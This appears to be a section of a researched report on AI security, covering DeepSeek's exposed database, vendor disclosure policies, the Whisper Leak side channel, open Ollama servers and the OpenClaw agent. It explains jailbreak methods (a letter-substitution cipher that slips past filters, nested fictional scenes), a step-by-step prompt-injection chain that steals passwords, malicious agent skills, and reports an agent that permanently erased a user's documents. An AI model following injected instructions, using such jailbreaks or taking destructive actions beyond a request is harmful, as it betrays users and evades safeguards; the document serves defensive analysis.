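Other companies sell protection against the same dangers. On 8 November 2025 the security company 360 released a white paper on large-model security at the World Internet Conference. The Chinese news site 环球网 reported in *乌镇峰会|360胡振泉发布《大模型安全白皮书》,构筑全链路AI安全防护网* (2025) that 360's Hu Zhenquan argued that traditional security companies lack a deep understanding of AI and that model developers lack practice in attack and defence. He said the industry needed a leading company strong in both fields, and presented 360 as that company. 360's products include an external guard for models and security features built into its own platform for creating agents.

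Security companies have found many real flaws in products they hoped to protect for a fee, so these interests don't make the findings wrong. But a buyer should give more weight to a score if the tester has published the attacks and the grading method, so that a rival can repeat the scan.

### Repairs and later tests

The test found 281 flaws, but that figure doesn't show how many the companies repaired or whether anyone repeated the attacks afterwards. A count of successful repairs would be informative for the 104 ordinary flaws, while the 177 model-specific flaws would need attack success rates from before and after the repair. The 2021 rules limit what testers may publish about an unrepaired flaw, but they would not obviously prevent the organisers from publishing such aggregate figures.

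It is unclear whether the organisers repeated the test in 2026. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of the Chinese AI newsletter ChinAI, describes a new round of evaluations that CAICT, the state-affiliated institute, started that year, but they are part of a separate programme. That programme's first batch of tests, in 2024, examined how well models' safeguards withstood attacks such as prompt injection.

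CAICT's results are in some ways easier to interpret than a total for 15 products. For example, it sorted coding models by level of risk and placed two in the high-risk group. ChinAI gives the individual test results for that group. CAICT and Ant Group also tested the full 671-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They found material in sensitive categories in 6% of the reasoning processes, which a tester who judged only the final answers could miss, and called this a new type of content risk.

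## DeepSeek's exposed database and how AI companies answer outside reports

In January 2025, researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, found a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It contained users' chats and secret keys. DeepSeek closed the database after Wiz alerted it, and Wiz published its findings on 29 January, nine days after DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1. Wiz chose to examine DeepSeek because the company was in the news, unlike the testers in the public test of September 2025, who were invited.

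### What the open database held

The researchers began by mapping the parts of DeepSeek's network that face the public internet. They found about 30 addresses, most of which hosted material meant for the public, such as the chatbot, a status page and developer documentation. Two also led to a database built with ClickHouse, free software that many companies use to store and search logs. Wiz says the search took minutes and needed only straightforward techniques.

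A database of this kind should accept connections only from the company's own machines, and require a password even from those. DeepSeek had taken neither precaution, and either would have stopped the researchers. One of the two addresses began with "dev", which suggests a system that developers use for testing. Companies often protect such systems less carefully than their public products, but this one held real conversations.

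The logs, which are running records of what software does, had more than a million lines dating from 6 January. They included chats in plain text, keys that programs use to identify themselves to DeepSeek's services, and details of the company's internal systems. A server may write dozens of lines while it answers one question, so the number of lines doesn't show how many conversations the logs contained. Wiz does not estimate how many people's chats were in them.

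According to Wiz, any visitor could read the database and fully control its operations. Wiz said that, depending on the database's settings, an attacker might also have been able to copy passwords and other files from the server. The researchers did not try this and say they only listed what was there, though they must have seen at least a sample of the log to know that it contained chats.

The error did not involve a language model and would have been just as serious at a hotel or a bank. Wiz concludes that the immediate dangers of AI products come from the infrastructure around the models. Wiz has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells protection for infrastructure, and its post ends by offering a product demonstration. One open database can't show which danger is most common, but the conclusion fits the GitHub advisories that Shifat and colleagues studied, in which most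 of the harm also came from ordinary software errors.

### What closing the database fixed

Wiz writes that it told DeepSeek "immediately" and that DeepSeek "promptly secured" the database. It gives no times, does not name the address it wrote to and quotes no reply or public statement from DeepSeek. Fortune (2025) also reported that the researchers had contacted the company. The only evidence of how fast DeepSeek acted is therefore Wiz's word "promptly".

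Closing the database kept new visitors out but did not address earlier access. A copied key works until the company cancels it, so DeepSeek also needed to replace every key that appeared in the logs. It then needed to check its connection records for other visitors and notify any users whose chats those visitors could have read. Wiz's account does not cover any of these steps, and an outsider could confirm only that the database was no longer accessible.

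It is also unclear how long the database was exposed. The oldest log lines were 23 days old when Wiz published, but an administrator might have opened the database to the internet only the day before, or might have deleted older lines. Wiz found the database within minutes, so others could have found it too, but there is no public evidence of whether anyone did.

It is also unclear whether the two-day deadline for reporting to MIIT applied to this mistake in DeepSeek's own server.

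### Reporting a flaw to DeepSeek

By December 2025, DeepSeek's home page had a "report a vulnerability" button that opened an email to a dedicated security mailbox, according to the *DeepSeek Transparency Report* from CRFM, a Stanford University research centre. The report scores DeepSeek on 100 questions about what it discloses, and gave it zero on all five about outside reports and incidents. The company had published no reward programme, no procedure for disclosing flaws, no protection for researchers and no account of how it handles security incidents or misuse. It may have changed some of this during 2026.

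A zero in this scheme means that a company has disclosed nothing on that point, though it may still have a practice in place. Stanford CRFM would also have given the point for rewards to a developer that openly said it had no programme, and DeepSeek could be paying researchers privately. But a researcher who writes to the mailbox has no published basis for expecting a reply within a week, a payment or permission to describe the flaw later.

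DeepSeek's terms of use are a bigger obstacle than the lack of a reward. They forbid users to probe, scan or test its software and network for vulnerabilities without permission, and forbid attacks on its models. DeepSeek reserves the right to ban offenders without notice and report them to the authorities. A registered user who repeated Wiz's search would break these terms, even if the user promptly emailed the security mailbox.

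Other companies address this problem with a safe harbour, a published promise not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith and follow stated rules. DeepSeek may in practice tolerate research that its terms forbid, but researchers have to decide whether to start without knowing if it will.

The terms matter less for research on jailbreaks because DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone download and alter the model. Researchers can attack a private copy without touching the company's servers. However, their results may not carry over to the hosted chatbot, which has filters that the private copy lacks, and a private copy doesn't help them find an open database.

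### How DeepSeek answered a jailbreak report

In April 2025, CERT/CC, the US centre that coordinates disclosure when a flaw affects many companies, published a note on two jailbreaks. One placed a forbidden request inside nested fictional scenes, and the other began by asking the model how it should *not* answer. Both worked with almost the same wording on chatbots from several companies. CERT/CC listed eight affected services for the first jailbreak and seven for the second, with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on both lists. It rated the jailbreaks low in severity on their own.

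CERT/CC published a statement from DeepSeek. The example in the report included what looked like the chatbot's hidden instructions and internal parameters. DeepSeek said the model had made these up, so nothing had leaked. It called the remaining problem a "traditional jailbreak attack", not an "architectural-level vulnerability", and said it would keep improving the model's protection.

The claim that the instructions were invented is plausible, because chatbots readily produce convincing text of this kind. Only DeepSeek can compare the output with the real instructions, but an outsider can do a weaker check by repeating the request in several new conversations. Genuine instructions should come back in much the same words each time, while invented ones will tend to vary.

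DeepSeek's classification meant that the company promised general improvement rather than a fix for these two jailbreaks by a set date. CERT/CC says that various vendors changed their services to stop the jailbreaks but does not say whether DeepSeek was one of them. Its record also lists DeepSeek as affected in the text but as not affected in the machine-readable status field, so a security team that filters records automatically could conclude that DeepSeek had no problem.

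A third report concerned code that runs in the chat product. GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, lists a cross-site scripting flaw in DeepSeek from R1 to V3.1, under a CVE identifier published on 3 September 2025. MITRE, the US non-profit that runs the CVE programme, assigned the identifier. The entry is labelled "disputed" because some third parties say the behaviour is intended. The script runs on a separate web domain, whose name suggests DeepSeek uses it to display web pages the chatbot writes. If so, the domain is meant to run code, and the danger depends on how well DeepSeek isolates it from users' accounts and chats. The entry includes no statement from DeepSeek, which could settle much of the dispute by explaining how it isolates the domain.

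### What AI companies accept from outsiders

A mailbox like DeepSeek's is the simplest way to receive reports. A disclosure policy adds rules about which products researchers may test, which flaws count and how quickly the company will reply. A reward programme, or bug bounty, adds payment. Security response centres in China often provide all three.

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined what 264 AI vendors offer. They took the vendors' names from product lists by Gartner, a US market-research company, and looked for each vendor's policy on its own website, on bug-bounty platforms and through search engines.

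Of the 264 vendors, 96 (36%) had no apparent channel for reporting vulnerabilities. Another 40% ran reward programmes, 16% had a disclosure policy but offered no payment, and 21 (8%) gave only a contact. Among model developers, only 8% lacked a channel. Across all the vendors, 48 (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies.

The policies that do mention AI flaws treat them very differently. Piao and colleagues counted how often a policy explicitly included or excluded each type:

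| Type of flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of a security goal, such as access to another customer's data | 29 | 3 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by questioning it) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreak | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (made-up facts) | 1 | 6 |

The numbers are small, but the order makes sense. Companies readily accept reports of flaws that let someone steal data or a model, and they resist reports that a chatbot said something it shouldn't have. Google says in its policy that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that complete prevention may be impossible. Meta excludes problems that researchers cannot reproduce consistently, and OpenAI argues that jailbreaks are not separate flaws that it can fix directly. These same features make it hard to prove that a jailbreak has been fixed.

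There are also arguments for accepting reports about jailbreaks and harmful content. Anthropic extended its reward programme to jailbreaks because it believes safeguards improve when outsiders attack them. The public complains about AI content far more than about break-ins. In a database of AI incidents, Piao and colleagues found that discrimination, toxicity and misinformation made up 41% of the cases linked to vendors in their sample, but only 5% of vendors accept reports about such content. They recommend a separate channel through which companies at least count these reports and watch for trends, but don't conclude that companies should pay for every offensive answer.

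How a researcher describes a flaw can affect whether a company accepts the report, because one flaw can fit several rows of the table. For example, a report on the hidden instruction on the hotel's web page that sends a user's calendar to a stranger may be excluded if it is headed "prompt injection". If the report demonstrates the theft of the calendar, it describes a breach of a security goal, which nearly every policy with a stated view accepts.

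Payment also varies. Only 33 reward programmes published prices that cover AI flaws. Of these, 20 paid the same as for ordinary flaws of equal severity, nine paid more than they did for most ordinary flaws, and four paid less. None offered more for an AI flaw than its top reward for an ordinary one.

### DeepSeek and other Chinese companies compared

Compared with these results, DeepSeek's arrangements in December 2025 were limited for a developer of widely used models, but not unusual among AI vendors.

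| | DeepSeek, December 2025 | Vendors studied by Piao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Public address | Yes, a security mailbox | 64% have some channel |
| AI flaws in scope | No published scope | 18% mention AI flaws |
| Jailbreaks | No published rule; told CERT/CC that one was not an architectural vulnerability | 3 accept, 8 exclude |
| Reward | None published | 40% run a reward programme |
| Promised response | None published | 65% of policies that mention AI; 31% of the others |
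| Protection for researchers | None published; terms forbid testing without permission | 67% of policies that mention AI; 18% of the others |
| Rules on publishing a flaw | None published | 56% of policies that mention AI; 50% of the others |

This comparison omits Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu, Ant Group, Z.ai (the international name of Zhipu AI) and Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models. Their current terms have not been checked, so their absence does not suggest that they lack a reporting channel, refuse jailbreak reports or pay no rewards.

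Piao and colleagues name two Chinese vendors in their text, DeepSeek and Huawei. They place Huawei among 115 "silent" vendors, which accept reports but don't mention AI. By that definition, DeepSeek's mailbox would put it in the same group. Silent vendors may still fix AI flaws. Cursor, a US company that makes an AI programming tool, has a policy that doesn't mention AI, but it has fixed a flaw that let an attacker run commands through a prompt injection.

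The 36% figure may be less reliable for Chinese vendors than for American ones. Piao and colleagues searched HackerOne, Bugcrowd and Huntr, which mainly serve an international public, but a Chinese company may take reports through its own response centre or a Chinese platform such as Butian. The team also checked company websites and acknowledges that it may have missed some channels. It argues, reasonably, that a researcher would have had the same difficulty finding them, but researchers in China would probably have known about the local channels.

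Seven vendors made AI-related changes to their policies in 2023, at least twenty did in 2024, and more than fifteen had in 2025 by August. The share of policies that mention AI is therefore probably higher in late 2026 than the 18% in the study.

Even when a policy is clear, a researcher may not know where to send a report. Many apps run on a model that another company developed, and users often can't tell which one. Piao and colleagues suggest that app companies either forward reports to the model's developer or name the developer and its reporting channel. This helps less with open-weight models, because their developers can't repair the copy that an app is using.

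### Whisper Leak: one flaw, many companies

A written policy doesn't show how a company responds to an actual report. Responses are easier to compare when researchers report one flaw to many companies at once. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) describes such a case. McDonald and Bar Or both work for Microsoft, one of the companies affected.

Most chatbots send an answer a few words at a time, so the user can start reading before it is finished. Encryption hides the words from anyone watching the connection, such as an internet provider or someone on the same wifi, but not the size of each piece or the time between pieces. McDonald and Bar Or tested whether these patterns reveal what the user asked about.

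They wrote 100 versions of a question about one topic, the legality of money laundering. They sent each version 100 times to 28 models, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions, and recorded the encrypted traffic. They then trained classifiers to recognise the topic from sizes and timings alone, and tested them on versions of the question the classifiers had not seen. On their measure, 100% means finding every target conversation with no false alarms. The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models. R1 on DeepSeek's own service reached 99.4%, and two of Alibaba's Qwen models reached about 99%.

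The weakness lies mainly in how a company delivers the answers, so the company that hosts the model has to fix it. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini scored 98.6% on OpenAI's servers and 93.4% on Microsoft's. Changes to DeepSeek's own servers, for example, won't protect someone who uses R1 through Microsoft.

McDonald and Bar Or also projected that, if only one conversation in about 10,000 concerned the topic, an eavesdropper could find half of the target conversations on DeepSeek's R1 service with no false alarms. They rightly advise caution about this projection. The test produced no false alarms among 11,716 unrelated questions, but at 95% confidence the true rate could still be as high as about one in 3,900. At that rate, an eavesdropper would get two or three false alarms for every 10,000 unrelated conversations and, on average, half a correct one, so most alarms would be wrong. The experiment shows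 that the traffic reveals the topic, but it can't show that mass surveillance with this method would be accurate.

The two researchers write that they began notifying 28 providers in June 2025. Their results cover 28 models on the services of 11 companies, so they either wrote to companies whose services they had not tested or counted models as providers. By November, they could report these repairs:

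| Company | Repair |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | August 2025 |
| xAI | August 2025 |
| Mistral AI | September 2025 |
| Microsoft | October 2025 |

Other providers declined to fix the flaw, for reasons the paper does not detail, and several never answered despite repeated messages. McDonald and Bar Or do not name the providers in either group, so it is unknown whether DeepSeek or Alibaba replied. Seven of the 11 companies whose services they tested are missing from the list of repairs, and five of those are American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Groq and Lambda. Amazon and Google had less to repair, since the attack worked less well on their models.

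The repairs were also only partial. OpenAI and Microsoft added text of random length to each piece of an answer to disguise its size. In a test on GPT-4o mini at Microsoft, this cut the classifier's score from 97.5% to 92.9%. McDonald and Bar Or think the attack is probably no longer practical with current methods, but warn that better ones could change that. Sending several words together also helps. Alibaba already did this, probably for reasons unrelated to security, but the classifier's scores there remained high.

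The researchers published in November 2025, about five months after the first messages, which gave willing companies time to act without letting silent ones block publication. They also released their code, so anyone with the skill can test whether a given service still leaks. For users of DeepSeek and Alibaba, that test would be more informative than knowing whether either company answered an email.

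### The cipher jailbreak of 2026

*Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (Rivasseau, 2026) reports a jailbreak that affected models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The user teaches the model a code that replaces each letter with another, then sends a forbidden request in that code. A filter for harmful requests receives only gibberish, but the model can decode the request and answer it.

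The attack worked fully on Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3. It had minimal effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and needed a second, known jailbreak to work on GPT-5.5. Rivasseau, a researcher at McGill University in Canada, switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning for these tests. With reasoning on, the models translated the request back into English. The attack still got past the filters, but the models refused the request because of their training.

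The three companies responded very differently:

- **OpenAI** received a report through its dedicated form on 20 May 2026. Staff replied within days, asked for details and passed them to the teams responsible.
- **Anthropic** received emails at its user-safety address in April and on 20 May but gave no meaningful feedback. Rivasseau then wrote to individual researchers at the company, one of whom answered and promised to circulate the report.
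- **Google** received two reports on 20 May through the feedback function in Gemini and did not reply.

OpenAI's policy keeps jailbreaks out of its ordinary reward programme, yet the company gave the best response. Anthropic's policy invites reports on the safety of its models, and Piao and colleagues rated the company among the most supportive in their study. But Rivasseau found no way to report a jailbreak to Anthropic except the user-safety address, and the well-written policy did not get this report to the right team. The reward programme may have changed between the two papers, or a researcher who was not looking for payment may have overlooked it.

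Rivasseau's choice of channel probably explains part of Google's silence. An in-app feedback button collects complaints from a huge number of users, and Google has a separate programme for abuse reports. Google might have responded differently if Rivasseau had used that programme.

This case involved one researcher, one flaw and three companies, so it can't rank the companies' responsiveness. It does show that companies outside China also sometimes leave reports unanswered. Rivasseau tested no Chinese model and contacted no Chinese provider. The only reply from a Chinese company to a jailbreak report described here is DeepSeek's reply to CERT/CC. CERT/CC's involvement may have helped to get that reply, since a company that ignores CERT/CC risks appearing in a public note without its own statement. Researchers in China can't report jailbreaks through CERT/CC in the same way if a jailbreak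 counts as a vulnerability under the 2021 rules.

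## Unprotected self-hosted models and the Ollama warning of March 2025

DeepSeek could close its own exposed database in January 2025, but it had no control over copies of its models that other people ran. On 3 March 2025, China's National Cybersecurity Notification Centre, part of the Ministry of Public Security, warned that many people were running such copies with Ollama in a way that let strangers use them.

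### The rush to self-host

Within weeks of R1's release in January 2025, government bodies, banks, hospitals and more than 20 companies owned by the central government had adopted DeepSeek's models, some through an outside service and some on their own servers. The security company Qi An Xin (2025) complained in the February issue of its magazine that adopting a large model had become a yardstick for carrying out the national "AI+" policy. It wrote that many organisations skipped the security checks they normally make before launching a system.

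Self-hosting also let staff give a model confidential documents without sending them to DeepSeek, and the organisation didn't have to depend on DeepSeek's own service, which came under heavy attack in late January.

Ordinary users could easily learn to run DeepSeek on their own computers. In *DeepSeek 私有化部署和一体机*, slides for a talk on 24 February, 肖, 韩 and colleagues (2025) of Peking University showed them how to do it with Ollama, using a distilled version, which is a smaller model trained to imitate the full one. For companies, the slides covered vLLM and all-in-one machines, which are servers sold with the model already installed.

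### How an Ollama server ends up open

Ollama runs a small server program on the user's computer. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* explains that, by default, this program accepts connections only from the same computer. The program requires no password, which does little harm while nobody else can reach it.

Ollama's default settings alone don't expose a server to the internet, but they leave it without a password if someone opens it to outside connections. A hospital administrator who wants colleagues to use the model from their own desks can change one setting to make Ollama accept connections from any address. If a firewall separates the server from the internet, only people inside the hospital can connect, but if the server has a public address and no firewall, anyone can connect without a password.

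A visitor can then use the model at the owner's expense or delete its files. Qi An Xin reported that people were already using scripts to find open DeepSeek servers and taking so much computing power that some crashed. Visitors can also see which models a server holds. The security company UpGuard (2025) used this information in July to gauge how widely people were running DeepSeek. The danger to confidential data depends on what the owner has connected to the model.

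### The warning and whom it could oblige

CNCERT/CC's database, the CNVD, had listed the problem two days before the notification centre's warning. CNVD's *Ollama未授权访问漏洞* (2025) attributes the vulnerability to Ollama having no authentication or access control by default. The possible harms it lists include stolen models, false information fed to the model, misused computing power and altered settings. For remedies, it gives only the address of Ollama's website and a note that no detailed solution is available.

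The notification centre named data leaks, theft of computing power and interrupted service as the main risks, and said that most people who ran models privately with Ollama had not changed the default configuration. It advised users to restrict Ollama to local connections, set firewall rules, require authentication, disable dangerous functions such as deleting models, and install updates that fix older flaws.

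All of this was advice to the people who run the servers, and any legal duty comes from other rules. A bank with an open Ollama server is a network operator under the 2021 rules, so it must fix the problem promptly. It is less clear whether a student with a server at home has the same duty. The centre had no obvious way to make Ollama's maker, an American company, add a password to the software.

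The CNVD treats the missing password as a vulnerability in the product, but *Ollama Unauthorized Access Vulnerability Due to Improper Configuration (CNVD-2025-04094)* (2025), from the Chinese security company NSFOCUS, attributes the same entry to improper configuration. It also reported on 13 March that attackers were already exploiting the weakness. The first description makes the maker responsible for changing the product, while the second leaves thousands of operators to correct their own configurations. Both are partly right, because the operator opens the server and the product then lets anyone in without a password.

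### Where "nearly 90%" comes from

In March 2025, Chinese news sites warned readers that their large models might be running "naked", or unprotected, on the internet. The OECD's AI incident monitor carries a machine-written summary of this coverage, titled *Risks of Unprotected AI Large Models*. The summary repeats the claim that nearly 90% of servers running privately deployed models lacked proper safeguards, but does not explain how the figure was obtained.

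The claim has been credited to Qi Xiangdong, the chairman of Qi An Xin, but the number almost certainly comes from a scan by his company. Its February magazine, printed on the 26th, reports that Hunter, the company's tool for mapping devices on the internet, found 8,971 Ollama servers. Of these, 6,449 were active, and 88.9% of the active ones (about 5,730) were open to anyone.

In the foreword to the same issue, the editor wrote that 88.9% of *privately deployed large models* were naked on the internet. The scan doesn't support this much broader claim, because Hunter counted only Ollama servers reachable from the internet. If 1,000 hospitals ran Ollama and 950 kept it behind a firewall, a scan could find at most the other 50. If 45 of those 50 were open, the scan would report 90%, although the share among all the hospitals would be 4.5%.

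The method may also inflate the share of unprotected servers among those it finds. An owner who adds a password usually puts a login page in front of Ollama, and a scanner that reaches only that page may not recognise the software behind it. Qi An Xin's article doesn't explain how Hunter identified Ollama or tested for access, or say whether the count covered China or the whole world.

Attackers can also reach a server that no scan can find. Qi An Xin says that in a test at a large company, its staff broke into an internet-facing system, moved through the internal network and took control of the software container that held the company's model.

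Qi Xiangdong is a member of China's top political advisory body, and the March issue of Qi An Xin's magazine (2025) reports his warnings about AI security around that year's meetings. He also had a commercial interest in these warnings, because his company sells the assessments and access controls that the February article recommends. The 5,730 open servers are still a serious finding, but they don't show that nine in ten organisations had left their models unprotected.

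### What later scans counted

Later scans found more servers, but they counted different things.

| Scan | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Qi An Xin, February 2025 | Active Ollama servers visible on the internet | 6,449, of which 88.9% were open |
| Censys | Exposed Ollama servers identified with high confidence | 10,600 |
| SentinelLABS and Censys, over 293 days | Every address where Ollama appeared at least once | 175,108 |
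| The same scan | Addresses where it appeared more than 100 times | About 23,000 |

Censys' *Ollama Drama* found that over a quarter of the Ollama servers it counted used a port (a numbered entry point on a computer) other than Ollama's default. If Qi An Xin checked only the default port, it would have missed such servers, which would explain part of the gap between the two companies' counts.

The total of 175,108 addresses in 130 countries accumulated over most of a year, and 36% of the addresses appeared only once. Many were on home connections, where an internet provider may change a computer's address from time to time, so one computer can be counted several times. The 23,000 persistent addresses are better to compare with Qi An Xin's 6,449. The difference suggests growth, though more thorough scanning could account for some of it.

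The later scans do not confirm the 88.9% figure because they count only servers that outsiders could reach, and nobody knows how many private ones exist. They also do not show whether the warning worked. That would require counts of open servers in China from before and after March 2025, made by the same method.

SentinelLABS rates servers whose models can use tools as the most serious risk, and 48% of the addresses advertised this ability. It means that the model can write a request to use a tool, such as a command to run, but a separate program has to carry out the request, and a scan of Ollama can't establish whether one is connected. The share of servers through which a stranger could run commands is therefore probably well below 48%. At least 201 servers gave the model standard instructions to ignore its safeguards.

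Attackers are also looking for these servers. *Over 91,000 AI Attack Attempts Detected, Targeting Ollama and OpenAI-Related Systems*, an alert from Thailand's national response centre, ThaiCERT, describes attempts that analysts considered mainly reconnaissance. In one campaign, someone sent simple questions, such as how many states the United States has, to more than 73 AI services to find out which model answered.

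### Flaws in the software around the model

A password protects a server only if the software behind it is sound. 360's undated *大模型安全漏洞报告* describes flaws that the company's researchers found with the help of its own AI model. 360 claims nearly 40 flaws, but the report's table lists 35, of which 23 have CVE identifiers and 15 allow an attacker to run code on someone else's machine.

The report divides the risks into three layers:

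| Layer | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Someone tampers with the training data or the model, or tricks it with a prompt | A tampered chat assistant hides the user's email address in an image link, which sends it to the attacker |
| Framework | Software trusts data from another machine or a downloaded file | Horovod, a training tool, accepts only signed messages, but an attacker can obtain the signing key in about ten seconds |
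| Application | A product fails to check a user's rights, or what the user or the model sends it | AnythingLLM, a chatbot for a company's own documents, gives the owner's keys for paid services to anyone who sends a certain request |

All 35 entries in the table concern software packages. The report illustrates the model layer mainly with published research and known attacks and gives no comparable count for it, so the total can't show that models are safer than the software around them.

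360 also points out that a downloaded model file can be dangerous, because some file formats can contain commands that run when the software loads the model. Self-hosters can therefore let in an attack by downloading a malicious model, even if their firewall is set up correctly. According to Qi An Xin's magazine, the security company JFrog found at least 100 malicious models in 2024 on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models.

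#### llama.cpp: a flaw with a patch

llama.cpp is a free program for running models, and it can spread the work over several computers. One computer sends the others blocks of numbers, along with the place in memory where each block belongs. 360 found that the receiving program didn't properly check that place. An attacker who could reach the program could write data anywhere in its memory. By combining this with two related flaws, one of which let the attacker read memory, 360 could run its own commands on the receiving machine and from there take over the whole group.

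The maintainers made a conventional repair, adding checks on the incoming data, and published the corrected version, b3561, in August 2024 along with the CVE entries. 360 doesn't say when it reported the flaws, so it is unknown how long the maintainers took to fix them. Anyone can compare the old and new code, but a copy of llama.cpp installed in July 2024 and never updated still has the flaws.

#### Ray: a flaw its maker disputed

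Ray, a framework for running AI workloads across many machines, accepted commands without authenticating the sender. In 2023 the security company Bishop Fox reported this as a critical flaw, which received a CVE identifier. Anyscale, the company that maintains Ray, replied that Ray was meant to run commands remotely and that users should keep it on an isolated network.

Qi An Xin's magazine says the security company Oligo reported in March 2024 that attackers had been exploiting the flaw for seven months. They had broken into thousands of servers, tampered with models and installed cryptocurrency-mining software. 360 adds that isolation is harder than it sounds, because a malicious web page opened on a computer running Ray can make the browser send commands to Ray from inside the network.

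Anyscale's position was consistent, since its tool is meant to run commands, but its advice left protection to users who often didn't know they needed it. The argument over Ollama's lack of a password is much the same.

Maintainers may also leave a flaw unfixed because the drawbacks of fixing it outweigh the benefits. 360 found that certain unusual inputs still crashed the latest versions of TensorFlow and Paddle, two frameworks for building models, although researchers had reported similar problems years earlier. It suggests that the flaws remain because extra checks would slow down training, and because an attacker who could supply such inputs would usually have easier ways to attack. 360 published code that triggers the crashes, which appears to conflict with the 2021 rules' limits on publication, unless a provider's decision not to fix a flaw counts as dealing with it.

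### Getting a repair to an unknown operator

Shifat and colleagues studied GitHub advisories for this kind of software and found that about four in five flaws had been resolved when they collected their data, while 59 had not. Software written in Go, the main language of Ollama, had the worst record, with 10 of 22 flaws unresolved, though the numbers are small and cover many projects. About 65% of all the flaws were rated high or critical. "Resolved" means that the project released a fix, and doesn't show how many users installed it.

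Even users who want to update must first learn about the flaw. OSV's *PYSEC-2025-144* (2025), a record in a database that automated tools use to check installed software, describes a specially made model file that crashes version 0.3.3 of Ollama. The record listed the flaw under the Python package "ollama", which programmers use to communicate with the server, but the flaw is in the server itself. A tool that relied on the record would therefore have checked the wrong program. The record was withdrawn in June 2026, probably because of this error.

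Tencent's *Local deployment of DeepSeek carries risks* (2026) offers a free scanner, AI-Infra-Guard, that looks for known flaws in Ollama and similar tools. The scanner helps an administrator who already suspects a problem, but the owner of a forgotten test server is unlikely to run it.

Outsiders who discover an open server often can't tell whose it is. SentinelLABS could not classify the type of network for 16% to 19% of the addresses, depending on the method. Even when a researcher identifies the internet provider, only the provider knows which customer uses the address. A cloud company can warn the customer or disconnect the machine, but SentinelLABS notes that such controls often don't exist for home connections and small hosting companies.

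Chinese authorities can reach operators in China more easily than foreign researchers can, because internet providers there must register customers' real identities. The police could in principle use those records to identify and contact the people running servers at open addresses. It is not publicly known whether they did so after the March warning.

Ollama's developers could reduce the problem for new installations, for example by making the program refuse outside connections until the owner sets a password. Existing servers would get this protection only when their owners updated, and owners who had deliberately opened their servers might switch it off.

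## OpenClaw: official warnings about an AI agent with system access

OpenClaw is a free, open-source AI agent that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger introduced in November 2025. It was previously called Clawdbot and Moltbot. Users connect it to a language model of their choice and give it tasks through a chat app such as WhatsApp or Telegram. To carry out these tasks, it can open files, run commands and browse the web, and it keeps a memory of earlier sessions. An open Ollama server lets strangers use its model, but someone who takes over an OpenClaw installation may also be able to read the owner's documents and run commands on the machine.

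### How OpenClaw spread in China

By early February 2026, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu were renting out servers on which customers could run OpenClaw, the state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported. OpenClaw became a craze in March. People queued at pop-up events where technology companies installed the program for them, and dozens of companies released similar tools within weeks, according to The Wire China's *How the OpenClaw Frenzy Is Testing China’s AI Commitment* (2026). Chinese users call the agent "lobster", after its logo.

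The Chinese versions mostly make OpenClaw easier to install and use. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes five of them. Tencent's QClaw and Zhipu AI's AutoClaw run on the user's own computer, and users can send QClaw commands through WeChat. ArkClaw, from ByteDance's cloud business Volcano Engine, and MiniMax's MaxClaw run in the cloud. Moonshot AI's KimiClaw can run in the cloud or connect to the user's existing copy of OpenClaw.

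Some officials encouraged the use of AI agents such as OpenClaw even as others issued warnings. The central government wants more than 70% of enterprises in sectors such as healthcare and manufacturing to use agents by 2027. Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* reports that Shenzhen's Longgang district proposed subsidies of up to 2 million yuan (about $289,000) for OpenClaw applications.

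### How bad text becomes an action

Suppose the hidden instruction on the hotel's web page in the earlier example tells an agent to send the user's saved passwords to a stranger.

1. The agent downloads the page, and its text enters the model's input.
2. The model follows the hidden instruction instead of the user's request.
3. The model writes a request to use a tool, in this case to read the password file. So far it has produced only text, as a chatbot does.
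4. The agent's software carries out the request with whatever permissions the user has given it.
5. The contents of the file enter the model's input, and another tool request can send them to the stranger.

A chatbot without tools can't carry out the last two steps, so the user would see only a strange answer. Training and filters only make the attack less likely to succeed, but limits on permissions can block it. If the operating system prevents the agent from opening the password file, the agent can't leak it, whatever the model writes.

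One researcher uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that has private data, can communicate externally and reads untrusted content. Removing any one of the three would prevent this theft but would also make the agent much less useful.

An agent can also do damage without an attacker. A consultant in Shanghai told The Wire China that QClaw permanently erased dozens of his documents, including client reports, after he asked it to sort his files into two folders. Tiezhen Wang of Hugging Face told the same publication that a language model always has a small chance of choosing a wrong word, and that an agent turns wrong words into actions. The risk grows with the length of the task. If each step had an independent 0.1% chance of a harmful mistake, an agent would have about an 18% chance of making at least one in a 200-step task.

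### Skills from strangers

OpenClaw users can add abilities to the agent by installing skills, which are packages that other people write and share on a marketplace called ClawHub. Each skill contains a file of instructions, and some also contain programs. The 2026 paper *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* explains that the instructions enter the model's input when the agent loads the skill. An attacker can therefore get text into the model's input by writing a skill that a user installs, without having to lure the agent to a web page.

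For some time, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish skills on ClawHub. Attackers used this in a campaign that researchers call ClawHavoc, which the company Koi Security disclosed on 1 February 2026. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes how the attackers gave their skills names similar to those of popular skills and inflated the download counts and ratings. The attackers' skills installed programs that stole passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallet data.

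Security companies disagree about the number of malicious skills:

| Who counted | Malicious skills | Skills examined |
|---|---|---|
| Koi Security | 341 | 2,857 |
| Bitdefender | More than 824 | More than 10,700 |
| Antiy CERT, by 5 February | At least 1,184 | Not given |

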